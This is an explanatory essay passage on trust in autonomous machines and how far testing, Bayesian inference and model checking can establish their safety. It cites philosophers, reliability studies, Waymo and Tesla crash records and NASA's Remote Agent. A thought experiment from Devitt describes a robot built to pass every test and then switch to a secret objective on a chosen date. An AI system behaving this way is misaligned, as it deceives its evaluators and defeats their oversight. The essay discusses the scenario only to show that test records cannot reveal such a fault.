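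His point about responsibility is stronger. An airline can make promises, pay compensation and lose its licence, and no present machine can do any of these on its own account. (Daniel Dennett thought that a machine as sophisticated as the fictional HAL 9000 might be morally responsible for its actions.)

Ryan also limited his argument to narrow AI, systems designed for specific tasks. An agent that writes software, books flights and answers email fits that description less well than the systems of 2020 did. His reasons would still apply to such an agent if it feels nothing and cannot be held responsible for what it does. But people find it harder to judge whether those conditions hold when the agent apologises for its mistakes in fluent English.

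### Trusting the makers through the machine

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, replies to both Ryan and Hatherley. For Nickel, people trust something when they are disposed to let it settle a question for them, because they predict that it will do this well and think that it ought to. Suppose a doctor used to judge for herself which patients were likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and now mostly follows a program's score. She predicts that the scores will be accurate, and she thinks they ought to be, because giving accurate scores is what the program is for. By contrast, if a neighbour's dog has barked at seven every morning for a year, she may predict that it will bark tomorrow, but she does not think it has failed if it stays quiet.

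Nickel thinks the people who developed the program and put it into use owe her something, because they invited her to give up some of her own judgement. He does not think the program itself owes her anything. He and Ryan therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both hold people responsible for what AI does, and Ryan accepts that we can trust those people. They still disagree about whether talk of trusting the program hides that responsibility, as Ryan believes, or helps to explain how it arises.

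The doctor will probably never meet the developers. Nickel compares her to someone stuck at home in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers parcels to her building, without knowing whether it is one person or several. But trust in the makers cannot fully replace a judgement about the machine, because, as Nickel notes, good developers can produce a bad program and bad developers a good one. Nguyen adds that a climber with an old rope needs to know what the rope has been through, not what the manufacturer intended. He also points out that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their systems work. An honest company may therefore be wrong when it assures customers that a product is safe, although it is more likely than a dishonest one to admit a fault it finds.

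*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on African philosophical traditions to describe trust as a relationship in which the trusted party must meet expectations and the person who trusts must accept being vulnerable. It argues that trust in medical AI requires moral responsiveness and accountability as well as accuracy and transparency. At present, a hospital can meet that standard more fully than its software can. A patient given the wrong treatment because of a program's error needs someone to admit the mistake, put it right and change how the hospital uses the program.

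### What changes when a machine has discretion

UNSW Canberra's *Autonomous vehicles* quotes the philosopher Max Cappuccio, who thinks autonomy makes trust relevant to machines for the first time. He argues that a washing machine need only be reliable because it does not make decisions or navigate complex surroundings. An autonomous machine does both, and he calls complex, intelligent behaviour "by definition, unpredictable". He expects people to learn to trust driverless cars through experience, much as a rider learns to trust a horse.

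Baier's work suggests why decisions might matter. She argues that trusting someone with something usually means leaving him some discretion over how to look after it. Even a child sent to post a letter has some. If he finds the mailbox sealed, his mother trusts him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on top of the box. He can deal with surprises only if he is free to choose what to do, but then his mother cannot predict exactly what he will do, and people normally want a reliable machine to be predictable.

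Suppose a jeweller keeps her stock in a walk-in safe that opens only for the right combination. She knows what it will do in every situation. If an assistant gets shut inside while she is away, the door will stay closed. A guard who knew the combination would let him out, but he might also open the safe for a thief dressed as a police officer, or take a bribe. By employing the guard, she gets a better response to surprises but has to depend on his judgement and honesty.

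If she replaces the guard with an AI system that controls the lock and decides when an emergency justifies opening it, she depends on its judgement much as she depended on his. Nobody can bribe the system, but a thief who learns how to fool it may be able to fool every copy the manufacturer has sold. The guard also knew that she was counting on him and that he could go to prison for helping a thief, whereas the system faces no such penalty. If it opens the safe for a thief, she can sue the manufacturer for overstating what it could do, but she can't hold the system itself accountable.

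Giving a machine discretion need not make it much less reliable, because people can often predict its results without predicting its actions. Devitt recounts how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that shocked him so much he left the table. Yet anyone who had bet on AlphaGo to win the match would have been right. Devitt calls adaptability a "higher order reliability". For example, people rely on a rescue dog to cope with an avalanche even if it has never been in one.

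Motives can help with prediction too. *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018) describes the view that people who understand an agent's motives can predict its behaviour even when they cannot predict its surroundings. The jeweller may not know who will offer a bribe, but can be fairly sure that an honest guard will refuse it.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a failure. Many tasks, unlike Go, have no rules that determine who succeeded. Baier observes that the more discretion people give someone, the less clear it is whether he has failed them. Suppose the jeweller's system handles 20 alarms in a year and opens the safe for 12 of them. She thinks two of the openings were unjustified, and her insurer thinks five were, so she calculates that the system was right 90% of the time and the insurer calculates 75%. A failure rate means little until people agree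 on what a failure is. Baier also notes that a surgeon or a plumber can use this discretion to pass off careless work as an honest exercise of judgement, and a manufacturer could do the same with a fault in its software.

### Devitt on competence, integrity and risk

Devitt thinks management research is a better starting point than philosophy for building trusted machines. She adopts a model from that research in which trust depends on competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). A machine can supply competence, but she suggests integrity may need to come from the engineers and companies behind it, provided they report honestly to regulators and other experts who can understand the details.

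One of her thought experiments shows why competence is not enough. Malicious programmers build a robot that passes every test and works well for years, then switches to a secret objective on a date they chose in advance. Its good record is no evidence of what it will do after that date. Investigators could discover the danger only by finding the instruction in its software or learning what the programmers intended. Baier's distinction also fits this case, because the programmers have betrayed the robot's users even if the robot cannot betray them.

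Devitt also proposes that trust in a machine rises with its competence up to the human level and then falls, as people can no longer follow what it does. She says this needs testing. AlphaGo's strange move is weak evidence for it, because Lee was playing against the program rather than depending on it, and someone who needed AlphaGo to win might have been delighted by the move.

She also points out that people accept privacy policies from companies they do not trust, and that may sell their data, because they want the service. She therefore suggests that it may be better to study reliance as a measure of risk aversion, with trustworthiness as one part of it. But reliance also depends on what people believe the risk is and what alternatives they have. Suppose two patients refuse an operation by a robot. One believes that it fails one time in ten. The other believes that it fails one time in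 1,000 but cannot bear even that risk. A third patient is just as frightened as the second but agrees, because no human surgeon is available. Judging by their decisions alone, a researcher would think the first two were equally cautious and the third was brave. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask what they believed about the robot, and such beliefs are much of what psychologists mean by trust.

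### Who answers for a failure

Ryan's main practical worry is that companies will use talk of trustworthy AI to shift blame onto their products. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies already answer for the other products they sell, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility because its car had made the decision. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) shares part of Ryan's concern and warns that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see AI as more human than it is.

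Neither work measures whether the word "trust" changes whom people blame. Nickel doubts that it has much effect, and suggests that gaps in responsibility arise because so many people and organisations help to design, install and maintain a system. The Tempe crash fits his explanation better, since the blame fell mostly on the person closest to the crash rather than on the car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and later charged the test operator, although the NTSB criticised both.

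Courts can assign liability without deciding whether anyone trusted a machine. A buyer can also settle in the contract who will pay if the machine fails. A jeweller, for example, could require the manufacturer of the system controlling the safe to cover any theft that occurs because the system opened it.

The dispute matters more for what people check before they use a machine. Someone who only relies on a machine needs to know how often it fails at the task, while someone who also trusts its makers needs to know what else they, or the organisation that installed it, are using it for. In one of Nickel's examples, managers use a medical program to compare doctors' performance without telling them. The doctors would have grounds for complaint even if the program's predictions about patients were perfect. Nickel recommends asking which question the doctor is leaving to the program, whether there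 are good reasons to do so, whether the doctor knows those reasons, and whether the program's authority has proper limits.

Managers also need to be careful when they tell staff to trust a machine. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers often connect trust with not monitoring the trusted party, while a well-known theory by Mayer and colleagues separates the two. A manager who tells her programmers to trust an AI agent may only want them to use it more. If they think she means they can stop reviewing its work, more of its errors will reach customers. She could avoid this by saying which tasks to give the agent and which of its changes they must still read.

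## How much testing can show about an autonomous machine

A buyer who wants to know how often a machine fails can run it and count the failures. This works well for a machine that fails fairly often, but if a machine must almost never fail, the test would usually have to run for far longer than anyone can wait.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines between wards and completes 300 trips without a mistake. If it fails on a fraction p of its trips, and each trip is independent of the others, its chance of completing n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to exp(−np) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a record, set this chance to 5%:

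exp(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trips without a failure, the upper limit on a robot's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A robot that fails on 1% of its trips has only a 5% chance of such a record, and a worse robot has a smaller chance. Engineers would say they have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same rule works for hours or miles, and halving the limit takes twice as much testing. In a test of n trips, hours or miles, the limit rises to about 4.7/n if the robot fails once and about 6.3/n if it fails twice.

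*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this kind of confidence from the probability that the machine is good enough, because the two are easily confused. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 robots, of which 990 fail on 2% of their trips and ten never fail. If the test is 300 trips without a failure, about two of the bad robots will pass by luck, along with all ten good ones. A robot that passes therefore has about a one in five chance of being bad. Nobody can work out that chance without knowing something about the robots before the test.

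### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known extreme target, civil aviation's limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

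The target is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. The aviation target, as usually quoted, also excludes software faults, which they consider unreasonable when everyone else on the project has to put numbers on the risk.

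Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see even one failure. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tenth of what the aviation target allows.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
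| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that budgets would rarely stretch to more than ten copies of such a system.

Faster testing helps with a few systems that receive inputs rarely. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has to get at least 360,000 right in ten hours. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing such a system would take about 16 months if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. But slow systems usually take longer than that to process each input, and someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

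Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a certain time without failing. On their model, this observer should give the program a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, the program must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

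Both papers are about what engineers can show before a system goes into service. Some complex systems are extremely reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' outage a year until a large failure in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were from years of use by many customers.

### Why fixing faults does not remove the limit

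Engineers repair a program when it fails in a test, so the finished version should fail less often than it did during testing. Statisticians have developed reliability growth models, which use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. These models can be accurate for modest reliability targets, but further testing and repair bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one of them improves reliability only slightly.

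Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was about 1/22 of the total testing time. After 130 failures, the average had grown more than threefold but was only 1/70 of the total testing time. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

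Butler and Finelli tried to extend such a trend to the low failure rates required in aviation. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and they would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only way to be sure from testing alone is to run the repaired version for a long time, which brings back the original problem.

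A good development method doesn't provide enough evidence either. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten earlier products and all ten met their targets. If nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting its target. An 8% risk of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft's controls. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

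### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Driverless cars have a less demanding safety target than aircraft because they only have to match human drivers. Americans drove about 92 million miles for each road death in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe.

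The 3/n rule gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Each death during the test increases the distance required.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
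| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

It takes much longer to show that the cars are slightly safer than people. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. Over five billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. A difference of 11 is barely large enough to rule out luck, so the test needs roughly five billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars more than 225 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

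Testing can show less about rarer events, so its limit depends on which events the tester counts. Zhao and colleagues consider industrial and farm vehicles in restricted areas, for which one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. About 3,000 miles without a failure would be enough to show that a vehicle meets this standard, and one vehicle could cover that distance in a few months.

### Adding what engineers know before the test

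Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. The car's makers have also examined the design, run simulations and tested the parts. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the results of road tests. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, together called the prior, and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in.

Nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer may have good reason to say "I am 90% confident that the car meets its target", but she has no basis for dividing the remaining 10% among all the worse failure rates. Statisticians often fill the gap with a convenient formula, and when a test produces few failures or none, the details of that formula can decide the result.

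Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor to state only what she can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with her statement. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose goal is 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles, which would make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Before any road tests, its engineers are 90% confident that the cars meet this goal. They might base this confidence on a simple safety system, checked separately, that stops the car if the main software fails. They want the road tests to make them 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

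If no one dies during the test, the least favourable prior puts all of the 90% exactly at the goal and all of the other 10% just above the human death rate. The 10% goes there because a car only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest to tell from a safe one. A much more dangerous car would soon kill someone and fail the test.

The update is easiest to follow in odds. The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Let p be the human death rate per mile and ε the company's goal. A car at the goal drives n miles without a death with probability exp(−εn), and a car just worse than a human driver does so with probability exp(−pn). Each death-free test therefore multiplies the odds by exp((p − ε)n), which gives

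n = ln(2.11) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This distance, 69 million miles, is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's. It is shorter almost entirely because of the engineers' initial confidence. Driving 69 million miles without a death is weak evidence of safety, since a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would do so 47% of the time.

If the initial confidence is unjustified, so is the conclusion. The table shows the same formula's results for other levels of initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues published the distances for 90% and 10%.

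| Justified confidence before the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |

An engineer who started with 95% confidence would not need to test the car on the road at all. The method helps engineers avoid unintended assumptions, but it cannot show whether the starting confidence of 90% was right.

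A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how such confidence can be misplaced. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, a manoeuvre meant to make a crash scene safer, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. An engineer who had based her 90% on the car's ability to reach a safe place would have been relying on the function that added to the pedestrian's injuries.

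The method also becomes much stricter once someone dies. In the company's example, one death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable prior, a good car is now almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death strongly suggests that the car is a bad one. The result therefore becomes sensitive to the assumed lowest death rate that any car could achieve, which had no effect before the death. If the assessor could show that no car can do better than one death in 10¹² miles, the distance needed would fall to about 920 million miles.

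One of the method's developers argued in a 2025 post to the engineering mailing list *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the method is more realistic than treating the car as a black box, because nobody would build a self-driving car without first taking many precautions. But he accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence in a car after it has driven safely depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand.

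### When the software or the roads change

All these calculations assume that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, but a driverless car may receive new software every few weeks. Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and gets an update every four weeks. It collects 20 million miles on each version, about a fourteenth of the 275 million it would need. If every update restarts the count, the fleet will never reach that total.

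Most updates are improvements, so discarding the earlier miles would be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version needs when those miles are counted. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company believes the new version is no worse. If the company is certain of this, the new version needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a company that moves an unchanged car to a new city and believes the roads there are no more dangerous.

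The last figure is strange because the old version needed only 69 million miles from scratch. The company was 90% confident at the start that the old version met its goal. It has no such separate confidence in the new version and is only 80% confident that it is at least as good as the old one. If engineers examined the new version as thoroughly as the old one, they might need fewer miles.

Even a steadily improving record does not show that the latest version, the one passengers are riding in, is safe. A fleet's crash rate could fall for three years and then rise sharply after one bad update. A forecast based on the trend would miss this until the crashes began.

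Companies that test cars with a safety driver often publish counts of disengagements, occasions when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so trends appear quickly. Zhao and colleagues think it is dangerous to treat them as a measure of safety. Some drivers take over when there is no danger, and others miss a danger and avoid harm only by luck. As the car improves, its driver may also become complacent and miss moments when she should take over, and the figures would then improve partly because supervision had got worse. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements could also tell its drivers to intervene less.

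Autonomous machines also often meet surroundings unlike those of their tests, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. Simulators can cover huge distances cheaply. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had simulated more than ten billion miles by 2020, more than 36 times the 275 million miles. But a simulated pedestrian can do only what the programmers made possible, so a simulator that doesn't include a pedestrian lying under a car can't show what the car would do in that situation.

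### When test records leave out the details

Even a long and relevant test can mislead if its records are too coarse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or overrules it. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and a log that records only "one failure" does not show which happened.

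Knowing the type of error makes no difference if the monitor never fails during the test, but it can matter enormously after a failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error and applies the conservative method to it needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain her former confidence. An assessor who counts errors without their types would require roughly a thousandth as many, though she also believes she is being cautious.

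If the first assessor has weaker prior knowledge, she can never regain her confidence after a false alarm. When her evidence limits only the monitor's total error rate, it is possible that every good monitor occasionally misses a danger but never raises a false alarm. If this monitor raises one, she has to conclude that it is not a good one, and no number of later successes can change that.

These are worst cases with invented targets, and few engineers would believe that a good monitor can never raise a false alarm. The result also applies only between major software updates. It still shows that a cautious calculation can be over-optimistic if it starts from incomplete records.

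It can be hard to tell whether the monitor made an error. If it brakes and nobody is hurt, it may have prevented a crash, or there may have been no danger. Engineers have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their model of how everyone else would have moved.

Salako and Muhammad also examined the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. Failures often cluster, because a car may spend weeks in easy conditions and then meet a week of fog. Even a poor monitor can then be likely to have a long run without failures. When they allowed for this, confidence rose at first as good results accumulated but eventually fell, because such a long run suggested that conditions had been unusually easy.

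### What Waymo's mileage can settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, no company had driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo has since driven far enough to compare common kinds of crash. In 2025 its researchers published a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. For human drivers, it used police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same areas.

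Waymo's driverless cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. They also had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, but the interval was wider, from 39% to 99%, because these crashes are much rarer. By September 2025 Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles, with about 80% fewer injury crashes and about 90% fewer serious ones.

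Waymo's employees wrote the comparison and chose how to estimate the human crash rate. Their choice of estimate matters most for minor injuries, because people do not report all of them to the police, so researchers have to estimate the rest. But the difference is too large for the estimate alone to explain. If the true human injury rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, an 80% reduction would still be a 60% reduction. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports, and found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25.3 million miles.

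Waymo's cars have therefore driven enough miles to show that they have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places and conditions where they have worked. The mileage is also evidence of a reduction in serious injuries, although the size of the reduction is less certain. It is much weaker evidence about places with heavy snow, where the cars had barely driven, or about motorways, where Waymo began carrying ordinary passengers only in November 2025.

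Waymo's 127 million driverless miles are too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 1.4 deaths over that distance, and would have none a quarter of the time. By September 2025, two people had died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. Two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate between about a sixth of the national rate and five times it.

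A fair comparison has to include both crashes, even though neither seems to have been the Waymo's fault, because the national figure includes many deaths for which another driver was to blame. The national figure is a rough standard for Waymo. It covers rural roads and motorways, and it counts a death once even if several vehicles were involved, whereas Waymo's record includes every fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit.

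With two deaths, the extended 3/n rule requires 578 million miles to show that the cars are no more deadly than the national average, and each further death raises that number. For this reason, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that claims about lives saved are premature. Supporters of the cars can reply that fewer serious injuries should mean fewer deaths, which is plausible because similar crashes cause both. But a rare fault at high speed could kill several people without having caused any serious injuries beforehand.

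### Faults that the averages do not show

A car with a low crash rate can still have serious faults. Waymo recalled its software in February 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an angle. It did so again that June after a car hit a utility pole, and in May 2025 because of collisions with gates and chains. Each recall covered hundreds of cars or more, since every car ran the same software.

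In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. Austin's school district reported further violations after a Waymo software update meant to prevent them. As Littlewood and Strigini warned, engineers cannot assume an attempted repair has worked.

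No child was hit in these incidents, so they added nothing to the injury figures and could have continued for millions of miles without affecting the comparison with human drivers. People discovered the fault because school buses carry cameras and there is a clear rule to check against. Other faults may be just as dangerous but involve no violation that a camera can record.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and the regulator opened another investigation. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for a human driver may be right, but it depends on a model that Waymo built itself.

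### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In October it told investors that these cars had driven about 250,000 miles, and by then it had reported seven crashes to the regulator. That is roughly one crash per 36,000 miles, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be between one per 17,000 miles and one per 89,000.

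Tesla's crash record is not directly comparable with Waymo's injury rate or with police reports, because companies must report many minor bumps that a human driver would never mention. The Tesla employees monitoring the cars may also have prevented some crashes, so the record cannot show how the cars would perform without them.

Tesla also asked the regulator to keep its crash descriptions confidential, whereas Waymo's are mostly public. Without a description, an outsider cannot tell whether a robotaxi drove into something or was hit by another driver while waiting at a red light. At 250,000 miles, the descriptions matter more than the statistics, because seven crashes are too few to establish an error rate, but an engineer who read full descriptions of them could learn a good deal about what the cars get wrong.

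## Proofs, run-time checks and safety cases

Road tests measure a machine's behaviour without examining its software, which is one reason they take so many miles. Engineers who can examine the software have other ways to gather evidence. They can prove that part of it never does certain things, and they can add a simple system that takes over when the main one makes a mistake. Regulators and buyers then have to judge what the evidence shows as a whole.

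### What model checking can prove

Model checking is a search through everything a program could do. An engineer writes a simplified description of the program, called a model, and a property that should always hold. Software called a model checker then checks every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the property, the checker prints the steps that led there. If none does, the property holds for the model in every case. Testing cannot give this result because it only samples what a program does (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*).

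Suppose a hospital robot must never move while its medicine drawer is open. The model might record whether the robot is moving, whether the drawer is open and whether a nurse is pressing the release button. Three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 possible states. The checker might find that the robot can move with its drawer open if a nurse presses the button just after the robot has checked the drawer and before it sets off. A tester could press the button hundreds of times without hitting that moment.

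The number of possible states doubles with each true-or-false fact added to the model. Twenty facts give about a million states and 50 give about 10¹⁵, so engineers usually have to leave out a lot of detail. If they leave out a detail that matters, a correct proof about the model will not hold for the robot.

The property can also be wrong. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller that must keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. A program that grounded every aircraft would satisfy this rule, so regulators would also have to state how much traffic the system must handle.

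### Remote Agent

NASA engineers tried model checking on Remote Agent, the control system they had designed to run distant spacecraft without people. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed, timed commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that controllers instead gave Remote Agent goals to achieve within a certain period, and the software planned and carried out the steps.

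Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they checked part of this software in 1997. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a model of about 500, which took 12 person-weeks of work. One of the properties they checked was

□(broken → ◇informed)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". A task may depend on a condition, such as a camera staying switched on. Whenever that condition breaks, the software must eventually inform the task. Each search took 20 seconds or less. The team found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that they would probably not have found them by testing.

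One of them was in a task that looked for broken conditions and went to sleep when it had nothing to do. Before sleeping, the task checked a counter to see whether anything had changed while it was busy. If a change arrived between this check and the sleep, the task went to sleep without handling it. The team suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning, part of Remote Agent had stopped carrying out commands because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same mistake, a gap between checking for changes and going to sleep, in a part of the program that the developers had written after the 1997 check. Nobody had run a model checker on that part.

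Testing had missed the fault too. Remote Agent had run for more than 300 hours on NASA's test systems, and the journalist McHale quotes a team member as saying they ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth. By the 3/n rule, that record suggests a failure rate below 0.1% per run, yet the software failed within a day of taking control. Havelund and colleagues note that the order in which tasks run is very sensitive to small differences in the computer's surroundings. The fault was therefore probably more likely to appear in flight than in the laboratory, though the team may also have been unlucky.

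After the failure, some of the NASA researchers spent a weekend looking for the cause without help from the people who had already found it. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, built a model and found the fault by Sunday. This is weaker evidence for model checking than the 1997 results, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between two parts of the program. Before they ran the checker, some of them also recognised the mistake from two years earlier.

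The failure did little damage. Remote Agent had already met 70% of its test objectives, and it met the rest in a six-hour run that Friday. Engineers wrote a repair, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had had too little testing and the fault was unlikely to recur. They had allowed the experiment partly because controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command.

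### Proving that a machine chooses well

Remote Agent's fault lay entirely inside the computer, but many failures of autonomous machines involve the outside world, which is much harder to model. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports that such proofs have had limited effect on autonomous systems, partly because these systems work in places that are only partly known and can change without warning.

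In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) propose proving only that a machine's decision-making program never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. The program's beliefs are the facts it treats as true, which it stores in an explicit list along with its goals. A model checker can therefore be used to go through combinations of beliefs and goals and check what the program chooses in each case.

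A drone's program might store beliefs about whether the runway is clear, fuel is low and the wind is strong, which gives engineers eight combinations to check. By contrast, a model of the real airfield would have to include every place a lorry could park and every possible gust. Checking the combinations also lets engineers compare the program's decisions with those a human pilot would make from the same information.

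The proof does not show that the beliefs are true. If the drone's camera misses a lorry on the runway, the drone will land on the lorry even though the proof is valid. Suppose that in every 10,000 cases the camera misses an obstacle once, and the decision-making program makes the wrong choice in ten others where the camera is right. A proof that rules out wrong choices cuts the failures from 11 to one, and only a better camera can prevent the one that remains.

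Separating beliefs from choices also helps investigators. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Engineers would fix the first car by correcting its map. The second may not need fixing, although Fisher and colleagues say that German law does not allow drivers to break the limit even to save a life.

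The method will pass a drone that never believes anything is unsafe, so engineers have to show separately that the drone recognises danger. The method also needs a program whose beliefs and rules engineers can read. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no list of beliefs to check.

### A layered framework for certification

Fisher and colleagues build on this work in their 2020 proposal for certifying autonomous systems. They divide a machine's control into three layers, which suit different kinds of evidence. The table shows how these layers apply to an unmanned aircraft.

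| Layer | What it does | How engineers could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keeps the aircraft stable and on course, as an autopilot does | Simulated flights and mathematical analysis of the controls |
| Rules | Follows the rules of the air in normal situations | Model checking against the written rules |
| Principles | Decides what to do when no rule fits or a rule should give way | Proof that it ranks outcomes correctly, or test scenarios if the ranking is not explicit |

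Suppose the aircraft is losing power and can glide only as far as a crowded street or an empty field inside a no-fly zone. The reactions layer keeps it gliding, and the rules layer would keep it out of the zone. The principles layer has to recognise that a crash in the street would be worse than entering the zone, tell air traffic control and head for the field. Human pilots call this kind of judgement airmanship.

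Researchers had used model checking to compare an unmanned aircraft's decisions with some of the rules of the air. Others had made a first attempt to verify decisions in situations that no rule covers, using a simple ranking of outcomes. Fisher and colleagues say checking the rules is necessary but not sufficient, and knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer.

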